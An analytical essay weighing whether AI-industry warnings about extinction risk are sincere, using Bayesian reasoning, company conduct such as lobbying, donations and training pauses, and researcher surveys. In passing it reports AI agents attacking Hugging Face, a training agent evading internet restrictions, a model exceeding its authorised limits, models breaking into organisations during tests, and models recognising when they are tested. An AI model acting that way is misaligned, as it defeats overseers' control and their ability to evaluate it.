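Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, said in 2023 that the talk of extinction was a "quasi-religious ideology" that large companies used to promote their products and strengthen their position. Business Insider reports that she and others think hypothetical dangers distract from copyright theft and job losses. In 2026, Philip Ball's Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quoted Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" would neglect the technology people already use. Bode (2026) argued in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the coverage of Coxon hid the deadlier problem that American regulators no longer function.

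Roytburg and Miller set out the reasoning behind this. Researchers, money and public attention are limited, so if society spends them on an unlikely catastrophe, less remains for people whom AI is harming now, many of them from marginalised groups. The essay in Undark also predicts that "mitigating the risk of extinction" would amount to vague reports, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would cost companies far less than repairing the damage to jobs, equality and the environment.

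The usual reply is that a government can address both extinction risk and present harms. A regulator able to inspect a model for dangerous abilities could also inspect it for racial bias, and many people who signed the pause letter were worried mainly about present harms. Research on those harms has not collapsed. In Roytburg and Miller's sample of conference papers from 2020 to 2025, 2,959 dealt only with ethics and 2,874 only with safety. However, these counts don't show how many ethics papers researchers would have written if nobody had worried about extinction.

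Newspapers and parliaments can cover fewer issues at once than universities can. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* cites an analysis by the Tow Center, which studies journalism, that found disproportionate coverage of existential risk compared with inequality and other immediate harms. The charge that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms is therefore strongest against the press, which chose which warnings to print.

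But whether coverage is disproportionate depends on how large the danger is. If Hubinger is right that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade, the danger deserves more attention than almost anything else. If the chance is one in a million, the critics are right to complain. Whittaker and Ball think the fear is unfounded, but they need a separate argument for that, because the harm AI does today is not evidence about what it will do later.

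### Why they do not stop

When the extinction statement appeared, PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* mocked the industry for seeming to ask others to restrain it. Griffin compared the statement to a burglar lecturing a homeowner about locks. The contrast between the companies' warnings and their conduct is sharper now that they are selling shares. Ghaffary reports that Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, yet Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

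Amodei answers that the danger of AI depends on how carefully people build it, and that careful developers can influence the others. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely.

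A person can sincerely fear AI and still build it if they believe their involvement lowers the risk. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if only careless companies build AI, and 15 per cent if a careful one joins them. By this reasoning, that person should join in, even though a 15 per cent chance is appalling. Seymour makes the same point more critically when he writes that "the risk is the justification". Continuing to build AI is therefore weak evidence that someone who warns about it is lying.

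This reasoning may be wrong. Every company can believe it is more careful than its rivals, and some of them must be mistaken. A careful company also makes the others hurry. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race for superintelligence makes its rivals race for it too, and that even the best safety practices are still woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that his strategy also works from behind, though less well. That strategy could therefore justify a company that stays close to the leaders without trying to overtake them.

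Rivals would only partly replace a company that stopped developing AI. If the leading company is six months ahead and stops, each new ability arrives up to six months later, when the second company reaches it. If the second company is less careful, the world gains that time but has a less careful company in the lead. Whether that is better than the leader continuing depends on how useful the extra months are and how much the companies differ, and outsiders know little about either.

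Amodei's promise to stop is also hard to rely on, because Anthropic would decide for itself when the condition had been met. Mowshowitz reports that the share prospectus makes most slowing down conditional on the rest of the industry slowing down too. The prospectus also warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI can improve itself. A company with that business plan has a strong reason to keep believing that safe AI is possible. Its leaders could believe this sincerely, but their opinion is not independent.

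### What insiders know

Employees of a developer also have an advantage, because they see models and test results that the public does not. In November 2026 the Axios reporter Madison Mills found that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, according to the article Ya Libnan reprinted. Amodei confirmed part of her account. Professors could not have given that warning, because they had no access to the models.

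An engineer who has watched a model break out of a test knows that it happened and perhaps how, but whether a later system could kill everyone also depends on biology, weapons, the security of infrastructure and how governments would react. Most AI engineers know no more about these than other educated people. Ball complains that, after Coxon's resignation, reporters assumed the people who make the technology know best. The linguist Emily Bender told him that journalists believe both the industry's optimists and its pessimists while putting critics in a "sceptics box".

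Insiders are therefore most credible when they describe what they have seen, as Nicholas Joseph did in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*. Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years is a forecast, and his access to Anthropic's models makes it only somewhat more reliable than an informed outsider's.

### Who takes these jobs

People who work for AI developers often formed their opinions about AI risk before they took the job, though critics usually assume that the job influences the opinion. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic recruited chose the company for its responsible practices. Mowshowitz cautions that candidates might say so to seem like a good fit, but several well-known employees, including Anca Dragan and Joseph Carlsmith, had worked on AI risk before they joined a developer.

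Recruitment alone can give a company a worried staff. If 20 of 100 researchers are afraid of AI, and those 20 are four times as likely as the others to join a company known for safety, half of its staff will be afraid, even if working there changes nobody's mind. An outsider could easily but wrongly attribute their fear to owning shares or to office culture.

If Anthropic hires people because they already worry about AI, that weakens the charge that signatories who work there hold their opinions for money. It also makes agreement within the company weaker evidence of danger, since its employees would be expected to worry however large the risk really is. Shared optimism about AI's powers is weaker evidence too, because people who think the technology is overrated have little reason to spend their careers on it.

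People who think nobody should build superintelligence mostly don't apply to companies that are trying to build it, and employees who come to think so may resign. A developer's staff therefore includes few people who think the danger is too great to accept, and also few who think there is no danger. Geoffrey Irving, who has left the industry, gives a higher chance of extinction than Neel Nanda, who stayed at Google DeepMind. That difference is in the direction one would expect, but two people are too few to show a pattern.

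A list of signatories can't separate these effects because it shows only what people were willing to sign on one date. A researcher could separate them by asking people for their estimates of extinction risk before they join a company, a few years later, and again after they leave. A change after joining would suggest that the job affects their views, while a difference between applicants and other researchers would suggest that people with certain views are more likely to apply.

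### What one signature is worth

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, describes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. A reader begins with some probability that the danger is serious, called the prior. The reader then asks how likely a given person would be to sign if the danger is serious, and how likely if it isn't. If D means that the danger is serious and S means that the person signs, the rule is:

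P(D given S) = P(S given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(S given D) × P(D) + P(S given not D) × P(not D)]

The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured these chances. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is serious, and a person has a 50 per cent chance of signing if it is and a 25 per cent chance if it isn't. The chance that the danger is serious and the person signs is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The total chance that the person signs is 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.3. The signature therefore raises the reader's estimate to 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 33 per cent.

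| Imagined situation | Chance of signing if the danger is serious | Chance of signing if it is not | Belief after a signature | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing brings no gain or loss | 50% | 25% | 33% | 14% |
| Signing helps to market the product | 50% | 45% | 22% | 19% |
| The employer discourages signing | 20% | 5% | 50% | 17% |
| Signing is very costly | 10% | 1% | 71% | 19% |

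How much a signature raises a reader's belief in the danger depends on the ratio between the chance that someone signs if the danger is real and the chance that they sign if it isn't. If marketing gives people a reason to sign even when there is no danger, that ratio falls almost to one and the signature is weak evidence. The marketing charge is correct on this point, but it doesn't make the warning false, and the reader's belief still rises slightly, from 20 to 22 per cent.

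A conflict of interest can also give a signature more weight. An employee whose company dislikes the statement needs a better reason to sign than a professor does. People often find a claim more credible when the speaker loses something by making it, as Hinton did by leaving Google and Coxon did by giving up shares. An Anthropic employee's signature on *Pacing the Frontier*, which the company endorsed, belongs in one of the first two rows.

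When signing risks serious harm to the signer, a refusal is very weak evidence. In the last row, it lowers the reader's belief only from 20 to 19 per cent, because nearly everyone would refuse in either case. Most employees at a company that punishes criticism could therefore stay silent whether fear of AI was widespread there or absent.

The figure of 71 per cent also depends on the assumption that people are much less likely to sign if the danger isn't serious. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he is sincere, but they don't show that he is a good forecaster, and people have made sacrifices for many false beliefs. If the chance of signing is 10 per cent when the danger is serious and 8 per cent when it isn't, a signature raises the reader's belief in the danger only to 24 per cent.

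### How many opinions 533 colleagues are worth

Applying Bayes' rule separately to every name on a list would overstate the evidence. In the first row of the table, each signature doubles the odds that the danger is serious, so a reader who began at 20 per cent would reach 89 per cent after five signatures and more than 99 per cent after ten. The 533 Anthropic employees on the first day's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* would then make the reader almost certain, which is unreasonable because their signatures are not independent. They work in the same place, many of them read the same things, and some probably signed because a friend did.

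Statisticians have a standard way to allow for this. Averaging the estimates of unconnected people improves accuracy, because their random errors tend to cancel out. Errors that people share do not cancel out. If *n* people's opinions have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means no connection and 1 means complete agreement, the variance of their average (a measure of its random error) is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n* times that of a single opinion. The effective number of independent signatories is the number of unconnected people whose average would be equally precise:

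effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, 533 colleagues count as about 10 independent people (533 ÷ 54.2). That correlation is weak, and the views of two people who share an office may well be more strongly correlated. At 0.3, the 533 count as about three people, and at 0.01, as about 84.

If colleagues' opinions correlate at 0.1, they never count as more than 10 independent people, however many sign. Another 500 Anthropic employees would add almost nothing, while ten people unconnected to the company or each other would double the evidence. If the opinions of the 162 academic AI scientists on the 2023 list correlate at 0.05, they count as about 18 independent people, more than the 533 colleagues.

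These figures are also illustrative, since nobody has measured how closely the signatories' opinions correlate. Roytburg and Miller found that safety researchers form a fairly closed group, which suggests that the correlation is well above zero, but their figures for joint papers can't simply replace ρ in the formula.

Colleagues may also agree because they share good evidence. If all 533 had seen the same alarming test result, their alarm would be justified, but it would still rest on a single test. Outsiders would then learn more from a published account of that test than from another hundred signatures.

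## What the companies did after their leaders signed

A company's conduct after its leaders sign a statement is another test of what they meant, because supporting a law, holding back a product or funding a campaign can require a much greater sacrifice than signing. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in 2023. Meta's leaders did not, which makes Meta a useful comparison.

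### What each motive would predict

A sincere signatory should be willing to make some sacrifices to reduce the danger. They would support binding rules on their own company, hold back a model that failed its safety tests, and keep asking for the same protections when the political mood changed. They might still build AI, because they might believe that a careful developer makes the world safer.

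Someone who used the warning as marketing would repeat it to investors and journalists, sign almost any vague statement, and resist rules that delayed a product. They would also talk less about the danger to audiences that didn't want to hear about it.

A company trying to burden its rivals would favour rules that cost a small company about as much as a large one, such as licences and compulsory audits. It would oppose exemptions for small companies and press harder for the rules as more rivals appeared.

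Many of the companies' actions fit all three motives. Companies publish safety policies, hire safety researchers and make voluntary promises whatever they believe, because doing so makes them look responsible. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that promised internal controls and outside auditors. Meta signed it alongside the three companies whose leaders had signed the 2023 statement. No court can enforce the accord. Trump said after meeting the executives that the industry should police itself, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*.

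A company's support for strict rules is also ambiguous, because it might come from either fear or cynicism. Better evidence is who would have to comply with the rules, and whether the company still wants them when they are about to become law.

### Altman's two testimonies

Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before CAIS published the extinction statement. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. He also wanted companies to have their models tested internally and externally before release and to publish the results. According to Fortune (2025), he proposed a new federal agency to license and audit models.

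On 8 May 2025 he appeared before a different Senate committee, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Tech Brew (2025) reported that he now called government pre-approval of models "disastrous".

Altman was answering a loaded question. According to a machine transcript by Coconote, the questioner asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Few witnesses would have defended a process described that way, so his answer doesn't prove that he opposed every kind of licence. He also said that "of course there need to be some guardrails", according to the Tech Policy Press transcript.

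The rest of his testimony still shows a large change. His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), is mostly about data centres, investment and American leadership, and contains no request for licensing. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set AI standards. Three said yes, but Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

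In the same written statement, Altman was confident that AI would reach roughly human level in many fields while Trump was in office. Someone who fears AI and expects it soon should normally want safeguards more urgently. He may have decided that losing to an authoritarian country was the greater danger, since he wrote that an American-led version of AI had to prevail. thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes Peter Wildeford, who guessed that Altman was mainly representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

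Wildeford's guess is probably right, and it fits the marketing explanation better than the theory that Altman wanted licences to burden his rivals. OpenAI had more serious competitors in 2025 than in 2023, so licences would have been more useful to it as a barrier, but Altman stopped asking for them in 2025.

By September 2026 Altman was asking for regulation again. He told Axios that he had expected Congress to create a "basic framework" after his first testimony, and that "it appears to be very hard to get Congress to do big things" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). That month OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier and the public had become more hostile to AI, so the change could reflect either greater fear or a new political mood.

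### A Californian bill

SB 1047 gave the companies an early chance to accept binding rules. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it affected few small companies. OpenAI opposed it and argued that the federal government, rather than individual states, should regulate the most advanced models. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained several, and then gave the bill qualified support. Anthropic staff and some staff at its rivals supported the bill more strongly in their letter.

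The bill exempted start-ups, so a company that wanted to hold them back would have gained little from it. It might have hurt Meta, which has little control over what outsiders do with the models it lets them download, and Anthropic could have benefited from that. But Anthropic's amendments weakened the bill for everyone, including Meta, which suggests that Anthropic was not trying to burden a rival.

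A sincere signatory could oppose a badly designed bill, and OpenAI's preference for federal rules is reasonable in principle, since fifty different sets of state rules would be a nuisance. But Congress had passed no such law by 2024, and Altman was still complaining about its inaction two years later, so accepting only federal rules meant accepting none for the time being.

A chief executive's position in 2023 did not reliably predict the company's position on the bill. Two of the three companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement took the same side as Meta.

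### Money for and against regulation

In 2025 and 2026 the argument moved into election campaigns through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US federal elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while its rival Public First wants stronger safeguards, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

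| Donor | Recipient | Approximate sum | Recipient's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Stricter AI rules |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | Stricter AI rules |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million, with another $25 million promised and withdrawn | Light national rules |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million | Support for Trump |
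| Meta | Its own two super PACs | $65 million announced | Influence on state elections |

Anthropic pledged its first $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that the non-profit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections. The gift can still help the group campaign, because if it pays for other work, it can free other donors' money for elections.

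Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave to the other side, donating to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts the couple's political donations at $50 million, which matches the sum of those gifts. OpenAI has said that the gifts were personal, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. But the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes that OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future. Leading the Future's largest backer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

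Brockman did not sign the extinction statement, so he wasn't going back on his word. His donations are better evidence of disagreement or different priorities among OpenAI's leaders than of insincerity on Altman's part.

OpenAI's staff objected to Brockman's donations to the super PAC Leading the Future, especially after the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million there to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who, as Stan points out, also campaigned on AI safety. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe the dispute. Brockman eventually told colleagues that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and that he had no plans to give more.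 This is further evidence that staff can change what the company's leaders do, although he had given $25 million by then.

By the election, Public First had spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Stan cites a lower combined total of $79 million, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The tracker covers only House and Senate races, and Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race, so state races may explain part of the gap.

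The side that wanted stricter rules therefore spent slightly more, although Scripps News had reported that Leading the Future raised more, $125 million against $80 million. Leading the Future supported 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with ten out of 17 for Public First. These results are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

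Anthropic's donations are evidence against the marketing explanation, since a company that only wanted attention would not pay $40 million to help bring about rules it would then have to obey. They are weaker evidence against the charge that it wants to burden its rivals. Public First supported Scott Wiener, one of the winning candidates, who wrote SB 1047 and California's later law, SB 53. Both focus on the largest developers, so Anthropic would have to comply while most start-ups would not. But stricter rules might still suit Anthropic if it is better prepared for them than OpenAI or Meta.

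Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spent far more than any of these donors, over $445 million according to NDTV Profit. He was supporting Republicans in general, so the sum is weak evidence of his position on AI rules.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are more persuasive than its statements because they delayed work on its products. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, so the pauses probably delayed its main product by only weeks.

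A longer interruption began in September. An agent in training got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation in which its most capable models used tools.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Altman also signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its stock market listing while safety risks were mounting.

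Anthropic paused some work too, after its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The pauses that followed break-ins don't show whether the leaders who signed were sincere or were marketing their companies. Any company whose product had broken into someone else's computers would probably stop to find out why, because it would have to reassure customers and limit its legal liability even if nobody there believed AI could cause extinction.

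OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that its leaders meant what they signed, because the company based it on its own tests and made it before the public had the model. But businesses don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason. Meta delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If a company whose leaders never signed also holds back risky models, holding one back is only modest evidence of a signatory's sincerity.

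### Anthropic's dropped promise and Amodei's essay

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, four months after Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement. The company promised that, regardless of what its competitors did, it would pause training or delay a release if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. Under the new version of its policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would presumably decide whether its lead was significant.

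The change is consistent with Amodei's belief that the world is safer with a careful company near the front of AI development, but he already held roughly this belief in 2023, when competition was foreseeable. Anthropic gained goodwill from an unconditional promise while the promise barely constrained it, then withdrew the promise as models approached the point where it might have. We would expect this from a company that made the promise for marketing, but a sincere company that had promised rashly would do the same. To its credit, Anthropic changed the policy openly instead of keeping the wording and ignoring it.

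Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a collective version of what he had given up. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed to match that commitment, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

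Letting evaluators in is a real risk for a company, particularly one about to sell shares, because they might find something embarrassing. Anthropic's offer to slow down if other companies do the same is harder to interpret. It is the sensible offer for a frightened company in a race, but it requires nothing of Anthropic if the others refuse. Outsiders will learn more if the other companies accept verifiable limits and Anthropic then has to decide whether to honor its offer.

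Anthropic's contracts suggest that it does not expect a long pause in training. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. They include at least $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to Musk's SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. During a pause, Anthropic could use the computing power to serve customers or study safety, but it would be paying for capacity it bought in order to grow.

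Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's founders will largely control the company through a special share, and that with the employees' support they can overrule the trust that elects some of its directors. The founders will therefore find it hard to blame outside shareholders if Anthropic declines to slow down.

### The warning to investors

Anthropic's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" became public in September 2026, when Reuters saw a draft of its share prospectus. The warning remained in the version the company filed in October. American law lets investors sue over false statements or omissions of important facts in such a document, and deliberate falsehood can be a crime, so exaggerating there is much riskier than exaggerating in an interview.

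But a company has more legal reason to fear omitting a risk than overstating it. If one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster and the share price collapsed, investors could sue over a missing warning, whereas few people could show that a warning had cost them anything if no disaster came. Amodei had also talked about these dangers for years, so omitting them from the prospectus would have contradicted him. Careful lawyers would have included the passage whether or not the company's leaders believed it.

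Anthropic wrote that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*). This specific admission carries more weight than a warning about a distant possibility because it describes a present weakness in Anthropic's own work, which the company has little reason to advertise.

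The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety. The company had reported that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July. That looks low beside Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly, but it isn't enough to judge whether Anthropic is sincere. One week may not be typical, much safety work needs people more than computers, and comparable figures from rivals are lacking.

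### Google and Meta

Google has taken fewer public positions than OpenAI or Anthropic. It opposed SB 1047 a year after Demis Hassabis signed the extinction statement, and it apparently has not reported a safety pause comparable to OpenAI's. Its parent company, Alphabet, donates to both parties through an ordinary corporate fund instead of a large AI super PAC. Hassabis has proposed an international body to review new models, which would require more than the statement he signed, but he has not yet had to comply with it.

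Mark Zuckerberg, who did not sign in 2023, has acted more consistently with that choice than Altman has with his signature. Meta opposed SB 1047, and in July 2026 Zuckerberg complained about his rivals' talk of doom. In September, after Amodei's essay, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed to the Muse delay, which suggests he thinks companies can make such decisions alone.

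The table gives the reading that each act favours, in most cases only slightly. "Burdening rivals" includes large rivals as well as start-ups.

| Company | Statement its leader signed | Later act | Reading favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Extinction statement, 2023 | Opposed SB 1047, 2024 | Marketing, weakly |
| OpenAI | Extinction statement, 2023 | Altman rejected prior approval of models, 2025 | Marketing |
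| OpenAI | Extinction statement, 2023 | Paused training after its agents escaped controls, 2026 | None |
| OpenAI | Extinction statement, 2023 | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, 2026 | Sincerity, modestly |
| Anthropic | Extinction statement, 2023 | Gave SB 1047 qualified support, 2024 | Sincerity, weakly |
| Anthropic | Extinction statement, 2023 | Dropped its promise to pause alone, February 2026 | Marketing, weakly |
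| Anthropic | Extinction statement, 2023 | Gave about $40 million to Public First Action, 2026 | Sincerity or burdening rivals |
| Anthropic | Extinction statement, 2023, and Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Agreed to admit outside evaluators, September 2026 | Sincerity, modestly |
| Anthropic | Extinction statement, 2023, and Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Warned investors of existential risk, autumn 2026 | None |
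| Google DeepMind | Extinction statement, 2023 | Google opposed SB 1047, 2024 | Marketing, weakly |
| Meta | None | Opposed SB 1047, announced $65 million for super PACs and delayed a Muse model | Not applicable |

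## Surveys that do not depend on who chooses to sign

A list of signatories can't show how common an opinion is. Outsiders don't know how many people received the Center for AI Safety's statement, so its 689 names could be most of the people it reached or a small fraction of them. The organisers chose whom to approach first, and researchers who disagreed with the statement had no way to say so on the list.

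A survey can partly correct for the self-selection of signatories, because the surveyor picks a group without regard to its opinions, asks everyone in it the same question and counts the people who disagree. The result still depends on who chooses to answer, but much less than a petition does.

Self-selection can greatly change a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard University, the median audience member put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar at 40 to 60 per cent. In 2023, the median answer from published AI researchers to a very similar question was 5 per cent. The surveys differed in wording and answer format, and AI advanced considerably in the two years between them, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

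### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to its website, the first three surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The fourth is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For the last two surveys, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal.

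Grace and her colleagues reported the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They collected answers to the next round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes that round in detail. The main question in both rounds was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

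| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median chance of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share who gave at least 10% | A third to a half, depending on the question | 51% |

The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent while the mean rose by only about two percentage points, so researchers did not become twice as worried. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as slightly more than half of them give 10 or more. The mean is well above the median because 26 per cent of researchers put the chance at 25 per cent or more.

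The fear also predates the public statements. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016 about the probability of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", the median estimate was already 5 per cent. Those answers could not have been influenced by Sam Altman's Senate testimony, which came seven years later.

The December 2024 answers predate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the public resignations of 2026. The website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving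 systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. This may be the same survey, with those who wanted to stop development included in the figure.

The survey had 103 respondents, so a figure near 40 per cent could be off by nine or ten percentage points even if Cybernews had drawn its sample at random. The AI Impacts results are older but much more reliable.

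### The people who did not answer

Nine out of ten people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. About 760 respondents, or about 4 per cent of everyone invited, are known to have put the chance at 10 per cent or more. By coincidence, roughly the same share of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The survey is better evidence than the signatures only if people's reasons for not replying had little to do with their opinions.

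There is fairly good evidence that people unworried about AI risk took part too. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents. About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so unworried people did not leave in large numbers at the questions about extinction.

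Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent in 2023. This is the most persuasive check, because they had little reason to take the survey in order to spread a warning. Only about 10 per cent of all respondents called the subject a particular interest. Committed safety advocates therefore can't have produced the result by themselves.

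But these checks come from the 2023 round, and the response rate has fallen by a third since then. They also can't show what people who never opened the survey would have said. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 to see whether reluctant respondents answer differently, which would be worth a few thousand dollars.

AI Impacts is not neutral either. When the 2023 results appeared, the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* described Grace as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations to warn of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity, and objected to how AI Impacts framed its questions. Grace replies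 that work like this is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please donors. She also sent the 2022 invitations under several logos and found no clear effect on the response rate, though she admits this was not a careful experiment.

### What the percentages mean

Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of its extinction question. One version covers extinction or disempowerment caused by any AI advance, while another covers only cases caused by humans' inability to control AI. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, which includes it. But in 2023 the median estimate was 10 per cent for the narrower question and 5 per cent for the broader one. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

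Answers about timing are even less consistent. In the latest round, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to defend, and Portfolio reports that the survey's authors can't fully explain it.

Estimates of extinction may depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an earlier experiment, other forecasting researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimates were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results, because somebody who means one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 per cent than 5. That is a reasonable defence of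 the median, but nobody knows which format best reflects people's real beliefs.

The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" also covers futures in which people survive. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of respondents' estimates. Headlines that report the 10 per cent as the chance that everybody dies are therefore wrong.

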